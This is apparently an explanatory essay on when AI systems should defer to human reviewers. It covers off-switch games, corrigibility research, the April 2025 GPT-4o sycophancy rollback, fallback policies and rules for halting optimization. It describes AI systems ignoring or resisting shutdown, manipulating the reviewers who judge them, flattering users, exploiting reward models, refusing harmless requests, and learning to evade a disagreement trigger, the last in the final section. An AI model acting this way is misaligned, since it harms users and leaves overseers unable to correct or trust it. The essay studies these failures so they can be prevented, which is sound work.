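Handing a decision to a person helps only if that person decides better, on average, than the system would alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this choice. An AI system is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for a person. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the system off.

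### When deferral pays

Suppose the example assistant is deciding whether to encourage a user to call the sister they have quarreled with. The advice is equally likely to be right for the user, which is worth +2, or wrong, which is worth −1. Saying nothing is worth 0. Giving the advice without review is worth 0.5 on average. A perfect reviewer would approve the advice only when it is right, which is half the time, so deferring is worth 1.0 on average.

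Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer errs with probability e, whether the advice is good or bad, then:

value of deferral = 0.5 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 1 × e = 1 − 1.5e

This exceeds 0.5 only if e is below one third. A reviewer who flips a coin reduces the value to 0.25, so the assistant would do better without a reviewer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfect reviewer, deferral is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the system thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reviewer removes the losses and leaves the gains. But the benefit shrinks as the system becomes more confident. Let p be the chance that the action is good, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. As long as acting looks better than doing nothing, deferral beats acting at once when:

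e < (1 − p)L / (pG + (1 − p)L)

The table applies this to the same payoffs of +2 and −1.

| Chance the action is good | Acting at once | Perfect reviewer | Highest error rate at which deferral pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1.50 | 14% |
| 90% | 1.70 | 1.80 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.5% |

A disagreement trigger helps identify when to consult a reviewer, because an action is less likely to be good when the trigger fires. In the earlier base-rate example, 25% of alarms were real, so with these payoffs a reviewer who errs up to 14% of the time is worth consulting after an alarm. Without an alarm, only 0.4% of updates fail, so the reviewer's error rate would have to be below 0.2% for consulting them to be worthwhile. Cases that set off an alarm are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, so the developer should measure reviewers' errors on those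 cases.

People may also err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a curve on which the chance of approval rises smoothly with the action's value. At one setting of the curve, the reviewer rejects advice worth +2 only 12% of the time but approves advice worth −1 27% of the time. Deferral is then worth about 0.75. Some people are too unreliable for deferring to them to help. They argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

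*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies three assumptions behind the favorable result: the person is rational, asking for their feedback doesn't reduce the payoff, and the game happens only once. Small changes to these assumptions can remove the incentive to defer. If the reviewer in the example errs 10% of the time, deferral is worth 0.85, so deferring is better only if the review reduces the payoff by less than 0.35.

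### Systems that see no reason to defer

When a developer does this calculation, other people can question the estimate of p. If the system does it, a wrong but confident estimate can lead it to ignore the reviewer.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant called Rob deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure she would want it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer is perfectly reliable. If Rob must follow her answer, and there is more than about a 1.2% chance that it doesn't reflect what she wants, Rob does better by not asking. Rob might still ask if it were free to ignore her answer, but at an error rate of 2% it would book the hotel whatever she said.

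One reply is that a system should overrule an unreliable reviewer. Neth agrees that this can be reasonable if the system's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because developers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly in advance. Under this reply, they would have to specify the system's initial beliefs correctly instead, which may be just as hard.

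Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, an AI safety research organization, raises a related objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game. An uncertain system has reason to learn from people, but it can learn by observing them and then act on its own conclusions. Once it expects no more useful evidence, it has no reason left to defer. If it foresees reaching that point, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, since their model assumes the person's decision is the system's only source of information about the goal.

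Suppose the assistant learns what is good for people from how often they return, their ratings and their questionnaire scores, and flattery raises all three. More data would make it more confident that flattery is good for them. If a reviewer objected, it would treat the objection as a mistake.

Russell replies that a system like this must have ruled out the truth from the start, which a designer should never allow. A system that still considered the truth possible would act cautiously and ask permission, even to keep observing, unless observing was guaranteed to be harmless. Russell adds that if its final picture of human preferences were only 0.1% off, people would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts. Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule we currently know how to write would end up far from human values. He also thinks that even a perfect rule wouldn't make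 a system accept correction, because the system it produced would simply not need any.

Their disagreement is largely about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. This is a realistic worry for an assistant that learns only from well-being measures, because the measures alone can't reveal an error they all share. It is less of a worry if the assistant also learns from an outside check.

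### Private information

A system can also have good reason not to defer to a rational person who never errs, if each of them knows something the other doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The code is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. The person's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The table shows the value of running the code in each case.

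| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal again if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the person only some of the missing information can make the best assistant defer less often. This happens in a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person can see the full version number instead of only its first digit. The average payoff still rises from 1 to 1.33, but Garber and colleagues acknowledge that the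 payoff may not include everything the person cares about. This matters for well-being, where the system is likely to be maximizing a proxy.

### A rule the system can't override

Developers can avoid some of these problems with a fixed rule outside the system's objective, such as code that pauses an update whenever D passes a threshold, regardless of what the system estimates. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the advantage with an example. A system chooses for a person between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 to half of people and -50 to the other half. The person knows which half they are in. In 10% of systems, a programming error makes the risky option look good for everyone, so the system chooses it whatever the person recommends.

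The faulty systems lose 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative. An off switch that the system may ignore doesn't help. But if a fixed rule makes the system obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe option and shut down any system that takes the risky one. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Under this rule, the system also obeys mistaken reviewers, so deferral is worth 1 − 1.5e even when acting at once would be better. The system may also avoid situations where the rule applies. Carey considers rewarding the system for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a working system shut down, and the average falls to zero. A reward that exactly replaces what the system would lose works if avoiding the off switch leaves the system slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the system slightly better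 off. Carey recommends a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for developers to verify and that the system has no incentive to remove.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) changes the system's objective instead. It shows that a small set of goals is enough to guarantee that the system accepts correction in an adapted version of the game studied by Garber and colleagues. In the paper, an off switch counts as working only if the system ends up off when it waits and the person says no.

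A fixed rule makes a system defer to human reviewers when well-being measures disagree, but the system could avoid triggering the rule by keeping the measures in agreement.

### Sending conflicts to reviewers

In a December 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues test whether disagreement can help choose which cases reviewers should see. Their conflict-aware framework compares a reward model with the base model, which is the language model before further training with the reward model. When both of the disagreement statistics described earlier show a strong conflict over a prompt, the framework sends the prompt and the base model's answers for human feedback, up to a fixed budget. The developer uses the feedback to retrain the reward model, then uses the improved reward model to train the language model.

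A conflict can mean that the reward model is correcting the base model, or that at least one of them is badly wrong. Liu and colleagues find these two cases hard to tell apart automatically, so they treat every strong conflict as a candidate for review.

They tested the framework on safety and helpfulness, using a base model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 1 billion. For safety, they trained the two models on mostly different categories of harm, so that each had gaps. The table shows the results when another reward model supplied the feedback, at the strictest conflict threshold reported for each task.

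| Extra feedback | Safety score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Randomly chosen cases | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Cases of strong conflict | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Feedback on conflicts helped much more than the same amount of feedback on random cases. The result was similar when GPT-4o supplied the feedback, with scores of −3.53 for safety and 3.31 for helpfulness. Choosing cases by disagreement didn't help in Gleave and Irving's earlier experiment, possibly because their reward models were much more alike than the two models here.

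Liu and colleagues also found that stricter thresholds improved the results, even though fewer cases met them. But results also improved when fewer cases were chosen at random, so better selection can't fully explain the improvement.

These experiments included no human feedback, so they don't show how well human reviewers would resolve the conflicts. The framework also assumes that cases where the two models agree carry little risk, because the base model is already strong. Well-being measures can share errors, which makes that assumption hard to accept for them, so a developer who uses this method still needs random audits.

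### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to resolve a disagreement when it prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

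Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers created many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI's tests without live users also looked good.

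The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, Model Behavior, then tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI and the Times differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test that could have settled the matter, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

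Managers chose to follow the metrics, and OpenAI released the update over two days, starting on Thursday, April 24. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The full rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

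A disagreement trigger that compared only the metrics would not have fired, because user preferences, return rates and the other tests all favored HH. If OpenAI had counted the testers' verdict as another measure, the trigger could have fired, but managers already knew about that disagreement and resolved it wrongly.

OpenAI changed its launch rules in response. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' judgment and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try certain updates before launch.

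This case shows that a company can have the right warning about an update and still launch it. It doesn't show that expert testers are generally more reliable than A/B tests, because the testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and neither account reports how often that happened.

### What reviewers need

A reviewer needs evidence beyond the measures in dispute. Suppose a reviewer in the off-switch game rejects a fraction *a* of good advice and approves a fraction *b* of bad advice. Deferral is then worth 1 − *a* − 0.5*b*. A reviewer who trusts inflated ratings may approve everything, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. Deferral is then worth 0.5, the same as having no reviewer.

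OpenAI's managers weighed the testers' doubts against users' approval, which the update's new reward signal had encouraged. The company was also not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Reviewers of the example assistant should read whole conversations, including some from people who stopped using it, and see at least one held-out measure. They could record a judgment before seeing the ratings, so that favorable ones don't influence them.

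Adding reviewers helps if their errors are independent. Three independent reviewers who each err 30% of the time reach a wrong majority verdict 21.6% of the time, which raises the value of deferral from 0.55 to 0.68. If all three rely on the same misleading dashboard, the gain may disappear.

Reviewers also need authority to block a decision. The Model Behavior team could warn managers but not stop the launch. OpenAI has since created a council of outside experts on well-being. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising the company and asking questions. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in January 2026 the council unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely but said it was still coming. The company was also having trouble identifying minors, so the delay doesn't show that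 the council could have blocked the launch.

A reviewer who has authority but no time may still decide badly. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, without reliable speeds. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but the plane hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

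The handover added to the danger because it gave the pilots a difficult task and little time to work out what was wrong. A developer could make a similar mistake by passing a live conversation with a distressed user to a reviewer who has seen only an alarm. The reviewer should receive the conversation history and the individual measures, and a fallback policy should be in place while they read. Reviewers should also practice on realistic cases, since they may rarely see a real failure.

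Finally, reviewers should be independent of anyone who gains when one of the measures rises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff the company faced severe competitive pressure and linked to goals that included raising daily active users by 5% by year-end. A manager with such a target has a reason to blame the well-being measure when it conflicts with return rates. A developer can reduce this pressure by having reviewers report to someone outside the product team.

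### Who should decide

Who should decide depends partly on why the measures disagree. If the measures are accurate and the conflict is between two goods in one person's life, such as comfort and achievement, that person has the strongest claim to decide. If the question is whether flattery has inflated the ratings, an expert is a better choice, because many participants in the sycophancy experiments described the flattering AI as objective. Other people may also have a claim. For example, advice about a user's quarrel with a sister affects the sister too, but the developer can't ask her without revealing a private conversation. Instead, reviewers could read a sample of such conversations from the other person's point of view, or the developer could consult people who have been in the sister's position.

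Real cases often mix these questions. In 2020, some OpenAI employees worried that Replika, an AI companion app that used the company's technology, was risky for vulnerable users. Others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users said they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. Their accounts could be evidence of a real benefit, dependence, or both.

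A similar dispute followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The model flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". Individual choice works well for differences in taste, but it may not protect people whose choices put them at risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A majority vote among users would give this group almost no influence. A reasonable compromise is for experts to set limits that protect people at risk, and for users to choose within them.

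### When the assistant has shaped the reviewer

People are less reliable judges of an assistant if it has already changed what they want. Neth notes that a system's proposal can alter a person's preferences, and that the system may have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) therefore describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. In the off-switch game, a system that persuaded its reviewer to approve everything would have a perfect approval record, but the value of deferral would fall from 1.0 to 0.5.

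In the four-week companion trial, relationship-seeking AI increased people's wish for future AI companionship but had no detectable benefit for their health. If the developer asked these people whether to keep the relationship-seeking version, their answers would partly reflect its effect on them. The developer could also ask people in a comparison group, or ask users before they start and again after a break.

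None of these answers is neutral. People who have never used the assistant don't know what it is like, and someone may come to value it because it has helped them. A change in preferences is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a person's view. How the change happened also matters, as does whether the person would still endorse it if they knew how it happened. For example, someone may be glad that the assistant's advice helped them discover they enjoy seeing friends, but they might not be glad of a change that came from the assistant making them feel guilty for leaving.

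An assistant can influence professional reviewers too, by controlling what they see. Garber and colleagues study people who don't consider what the assistant's decision to ask might reveal. Giving such a person more information can lower the shared payoff, so the assistant can have an incentive to provide less. Reviewers should therefore choose which conversations to read and not rely on the assistant's summary.

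## Fallback policies and stopping the optimization

A reviewer may need days to investigate an alarm. In the meantime, a fallback policy determines how the assistant treats its users, and a halt stops the developer from training and releasing new versions.

### Four fallbacks compared

Suppose option B has set off the trigger. Compared with the version in use, its effects are +2.4 on returns, +0.6 on ratings and −0.3 on the questionnaire. Option A, with effects of +1.0, +0.8 and +0.9, may also be available. The table shows what four fallbacks would do.

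| Fallback | A and B available | Only B available |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No advice | No advice |
| Keep the last approved version | No change on any measure | No change on any measure |
| Choose the option whose worst measure is best | A (worst measure +0.8) | Current version (0, against −0.3 for B) |
| Act as a trusted human would | Probably A | Depends on the person |

Silencing the assistant can also harm people, because they lose whatever good it was doing. If the current version leaves people 0.3 better off than they would be with no advice, silencing it makes them 0.3 worse off, which is as large as the questionnaire decline that set off the alarm. Someone who writes in distress at night could lose far more.

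Keeping the last approved version avoids that loss but gives up A's gain of about 0.9 for as long as the alarm lasts. The approved version could itself be harmful, because the checks it passed may have missed an error that all the measures share.

Choosing the option with the highest score on its worst measure gives the highest guaranteed gain if the true goal is a weighted average of the measures with no negative weights. But this rule fails when a measure falls for a good reason. If a version lowers returns by 0.6 because it has solved people's problems, the rule ranks it below B, however much the other measures rise. The rule also doesn't protect against joint inflation. In the earlier example, it would choose the version that lowered people's expectations, whose worst measure was +0.9, over the version that gave better advice, whose worst measure was +0.4.

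A trusted human can use evidence that none of the measures contains. A counsellor could choose between versions after reading conversations, or the assistant could give the reply it predicts a counsellor would give. Deferring in these ways does harm when the counsellor is wrong, or when the assistant mispredicts the counsellor's reply in a case unlike any it has seen a counsellor handle.

The last approved version is probably the best default when choosing between versions, because the developer knows most about its effects. Overman and Bayati list other ways to choose a baseline, including picking the action on which overseers disagree least. A developer using that rule would choose A over B, but would also choose an option that lowers every measure by exactly 1, because D is zero for that option.

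### Handing over when the worst forecast is poor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) combine the worst-case rule with a trusted human, called a mentor. Their agent assigns a probability to each of its world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

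The example below applies their method to the assistant, with invented numbers for the expected reward of releasing each option.

| World-model | Probability | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns and ratings track well-being | 60% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Only the questionnaire does | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Frequent returns signal dependence | 8% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The agent adds world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches its pessimism level. At 95% pessimism, it needs all three models, which total 98%. It then judges each plan by its worst result among them, which is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, and picks A. At 50% pessimism, it would consider only the most probable model and pick B.

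To decide whether to hand over to the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, with more probable ones more likely to be drawn. It uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do, and hands over if the estimate exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin. If the estimate is 0.7 and the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent hands over 10% of the time when A is available and 30% of the time when it has only B. It always hands over if the worst-case value of its best plan is zero.

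Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody can describe the event in advance. The proof uses a hypothetical twin of the true world that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterward. Past data fit both worlds equally well, so they can't rule out the twin. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering the twin, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to a human.

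The chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where β is the pessimism level and w is the twin's initial probability. If w is one in a thousand, β must be at least 99.995% to guarantee that this chance is at most 5%.

The pessimistic agent still learns. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the chance that it hands control to the mentor falls toward zero. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

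The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are both among the agent's hypotheses. The mentor also has to be trustworthy, because the theorem doesn't prevent the mentor from causing the event. The full method is impossible to compute in most realistic settings, and the proofs set no limit on how long the learning takes. The theorem also covers only unprecedented events. Mild flattery has plenty of precedent, so the theorem would not stop a well-being assistant from flattering people more often.

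### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of decisions, any of which could cause irreparable harm. The paper multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the overall chance, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

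They first show that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right answer, so that asking in one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks therefore has to guess in most regions.

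The problem becomes solvable if the mentor follows a fixed policy that belongs to a known class and is simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that contradict the mentor's answers. At each step, it draws a policy from the list. It takes the action that policy proposes if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep its list accurate. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

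This design could catch some failures that a disagreement trigger would miss. If the assistant discovers a style of flattery that raises every measure, D stays low. The assistant would still have to ask, because no counsellor has ever chosen such a reply in a similar conversation.

The guarantee depends on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor approved in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Two quarrels between sisters may look alike in a transcript, yet advice to call the sister could be good in one case and dangerous in the other because that sister has been violent. The agent is also only about as safe as its mentor.

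Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from avoiding disaster to earning reward. They start with an agent choosing between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't find out which is which by trying one without risking low reward forever, but it can ask a mentor. Under similar assumptions, they prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often.

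They acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of similarity, and the number of questions can be enormous. If a single number describes each situation, the formula gives about 32,000 questions for a million decisions, ignoring constant factors. With ten numbers, it gives about 530,000, and describing a conversation takes far more than ten. Starting with a record of past mentor decisions would considerably reduce the number of questions.

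### Acting only where conflicting goals agree

An agent may also be able to do something useful before anyone resolves the conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from her words will be confident that she wants toast, and one that learns from her choices will be confident that she wants cake, so at least one of them will be wrong.

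The method simulates one agent that pursues toast and another that pursues cake, then mixes their behavior in a random proportion. It infers which single goal would best explain the mixture. Repeating this with other proportions gives a range of goals Alice might have. When the actual agent chooses an action, it penalizes any loss in its ability to pursue those goals later.

Suppose cake and toast are equally likely to be what Alice wants, and making the right one is worth 1. Making dough carries no penalty because both recipes need it. Baking the cake is worth 0.5 on average, but it has a penalty of 0.5 because it uses up the dough, and half the time she wants toast. Waiting has no penalty, so the agent should make the dough and stop. In tests in a simulated kitchen, the method balanced the two goals better than most alternatives, though it sometimes did nothing.

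The assistant could do the same for a person who is thinking of leaving their job. If ratings favor encouraging them to resign and questionnaire scores favor caution, the assistant could help them update their CV and work out their savings, since both tasks are useful either way, and stop before drafting a resignation letter.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that pursuing any goal in the range is never worse for Alice than pursuing the worse of the two original goals, which is a weak guarantee if both are bad. The method also treats anything the two goals agree on as settled, so it can't correct an error they share. In one test, both goals assigned pasta a small positive value, too small for an agent pursuing either goal to make any. The method used the flour for dough, which would leave Alice without pasta if she wanted it. A variant that considered more possible goals saved the flour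 but made no progress on the dough.

### A provably safe point to stop

These designs make an agent act cautiously while optimization continues. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask when to stop optimizing. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. The angle between two directions shows how much the reward functions differ, and at 0 degrees both functions rank all policies the same way.

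The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. An optimizer that starts inside and moves straight toward higher proxy reward also gains true reward, as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the optimizer hits a side, it has to move along that side, which may lead away from the true goal. For the assistant, one side might be the length of a person's evening. Once the evening is full, using the assistant more takes time away from friends.

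Each time the optimizer hits another side, it gains less proxy reward for the same distance. The stopping rule uses this decline. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, it could make an angle as large as φ + θ with the true reward. True reward can fall once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when cos φ drops below sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of distance, as a share of its maximum, the rule is:

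stop before the first step where proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × its maximum

When θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5. The table shows three steps of an invented example, with each gain expressed as a share of the maximum.

| Angle between step and proxy | Proxy gain | Lowest possible true gain | Highest possible true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
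| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

The developer should stop before the third step because that step could reduce true reward. But it could also bring a large gain, which the developer would miss by stopping early.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how much reward the stopping rule loses in thousands of small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. Optimizing the proxy eventually reduced true reward in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented the decline every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It therefore makes most sense when a decline would be very harmful, or when the proxy is known to be accurate, since the losses were smaller at small angles.

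The guarantee depends entirely on the developer's bound on the angle between the measure and the true goal. If the bound is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but accurate evaluation, such as expert judgment. Comparing well-being measures can show that a bound is too low. If two measures are 80 degrees apart, at least one must be 40 degrees or more from the true goal, so a bound of 30 degrees can't be right for both. But agreement between measures can't supply a bound, because they may share an error.

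### Stopping when a detector finds reward hacking

A developer who can't estimate the angle can watch for signs that the proxy has already started to fail. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for such signs. Its reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers that keeps what matters for human preferences and drops the rest. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model stood out from answers given before reinforcement learning.

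The detector flags an answer if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be that unusual, and the share of flagged answers measures how severe the problem is. Miao and colleagues used this share to decide when to stop training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The resulting model did better than both a model trained the ordinary way and one trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

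In one of their examples, a model trained with a standard reward model refused to explain how to put out food for wild deer and repeatedly urged the user to seek mental health support. A user questionnaire might not detect a failure like this for weeks. However, the detector measures distance from earlier behavior, so if the original model already flattered people, it would not flag flattery and might flag a real improvement.

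In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a held-out score instead. Their system checks the score after every 15% of training, stops a run after two consecutive declines and keeps the best version so far. They compared it with other stopping rules in simulations where 60% of the reinforcement learning runs began to exploit the reward.

| Stopping rule | Failing runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
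|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines in the held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% |

Of the runs that the two-decline rule stopped, 98.3% were actually failing. Waiting for four declines stopped almost no runs, and checking only after every 30% of training saved less than 1% of the computing time.

These results are probably better than a developer could expect in practice, because the researchers built the simulation so that the held-out score peaks and then declines in failing runs. If the assistant has learned to inflate the held-out questionnaire, the score keeps rising and the rule never stops the optimization. The rule is also slow, because with a questionnaire every four weeks, two consecutive declines take at least eight weeks to appear after the peak.

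### Freezing, rolling back and withdrawing

Stopping a training run and shutting down a service have very different effects on users, so an instruction to "halt" should specify which.

| Kind of halt | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze training | New versions and further optimization | Any harm from the version in use |
| Roll back | New harms caused by the latest version | Harms from the older version, and effects on people that have already happened |
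| Withdraw the service | All harm from further use | The loss of the assistant's help and company |

Freezing is enough if the trigger fires before the developer releases option B, but a rollback is better if B is already in use. Rolling back GPT-4o took about a day, so the developer should keep the previous version ready to run.

Returning to an earlier version doesn't undo the effects the assistant has already had on people, such as becoming dependent on it or leaving a job on its advice. An abrupt change can also cause harm, because people may have grown attached to the version that the developer removes. In the four-week companion trial, people felt sad at the end of each week. That sadness followed a short break, not a permanent loss, but it is a reason to expect that withdrawing a companion-like service would hurt some of its heaviest users.

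Stopping therefore has harms of its own, which the developer should weigh against those of continuing. If an assistant encourages self-harm, the developer should take it offline at once and direct users to human help. For slower harms, the developer could announce the change in advance, let people keep their conversations, and reduce the companion-like features gradually. It could also withdraw only the part that causes the problem, such as relationship advice.

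### What to settle before the first alarm

A halt creates pressure to restart, especially if returns and revenue are falling, so the developer should write down the restart conditions in advance. Someone outside the product team should have the authority to restart. If that person doesn't decide by the deadline, the halt should continue, since otherwise anyone who wants a restart only has to wait.

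Restarting the optimization should require new evidence, such as interviews with a random sample of users or a well-being measure that wasn't used in the repair. A repaired version that no longer sets off the trigger isn't enough, because repeated attempts can pass by luck or by learning to avoid the trigger. The developer should also say beforehand which result would keep the optimization stopped.

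Under the rule from Karwowski and colleagues, new evidence could justify further optimization. Suppose the developer stopped before the third step in the example because the true reward could be up to 30 degrees from the proxy. If expert evaluation then shows that the angle is at most 10 degrees, the threshold drops from 0.5 to about 0.17. The third step's proxy gain of 0.34 exceeds the new threshold, so the step becomes safe. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their results to check when an optimizer needs more information about the true goal.

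Measurement should continue during the halt. People already assigned to option B should still receive their four-week questionnaire, even if the developer has moved them back to the old version, because their answers are part of the evidence for the decision. The analysis has to account for when they switched.

The developer also needs rules for actions already under way. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out that correcting an agent's goal is futile if the agent has already made an irreversible change. For example, fixing a factory robot's reward function won't repair expensive equipment the robot has already broken. The paper proposes penalizing actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. This penalty made an agent cautious but still effective, even when those other goals were random. Krasheninnikov and colleagues built on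 this idea by penalizing lost options.

Suppose the assistant has scheduled a resignation email for tomorrow morning, promised to check in with a grieving user tonight, and half-completed a change to someone's medical appointment. Stopping every process would rightly prevent the email, but it would also break the promise and might leave the person without an appointment. A sensible rule is to cancel irreversible actions that haven't happened yet, finish actions that would leave someone worse off if stopped halfway, and ask a human to take over promises of support. To follow this rule, the assistant would need to keep a list of pending actions.

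### Whether training teaches a system to avoid the trigger

A system can learn to avoid interruptions without any wish to survive or any understanding of the trigger, if interruptions lower the score it is trained on. Suppose an assistant could earn 1 point in each of ten sessions with a user, but the trigger stops the conversations after the third, so it earns only 3 points. Training will favor a version that earns 0.8 points a session but keeps the measures close enough together to complete all ten sessions, for a total of 8 points.

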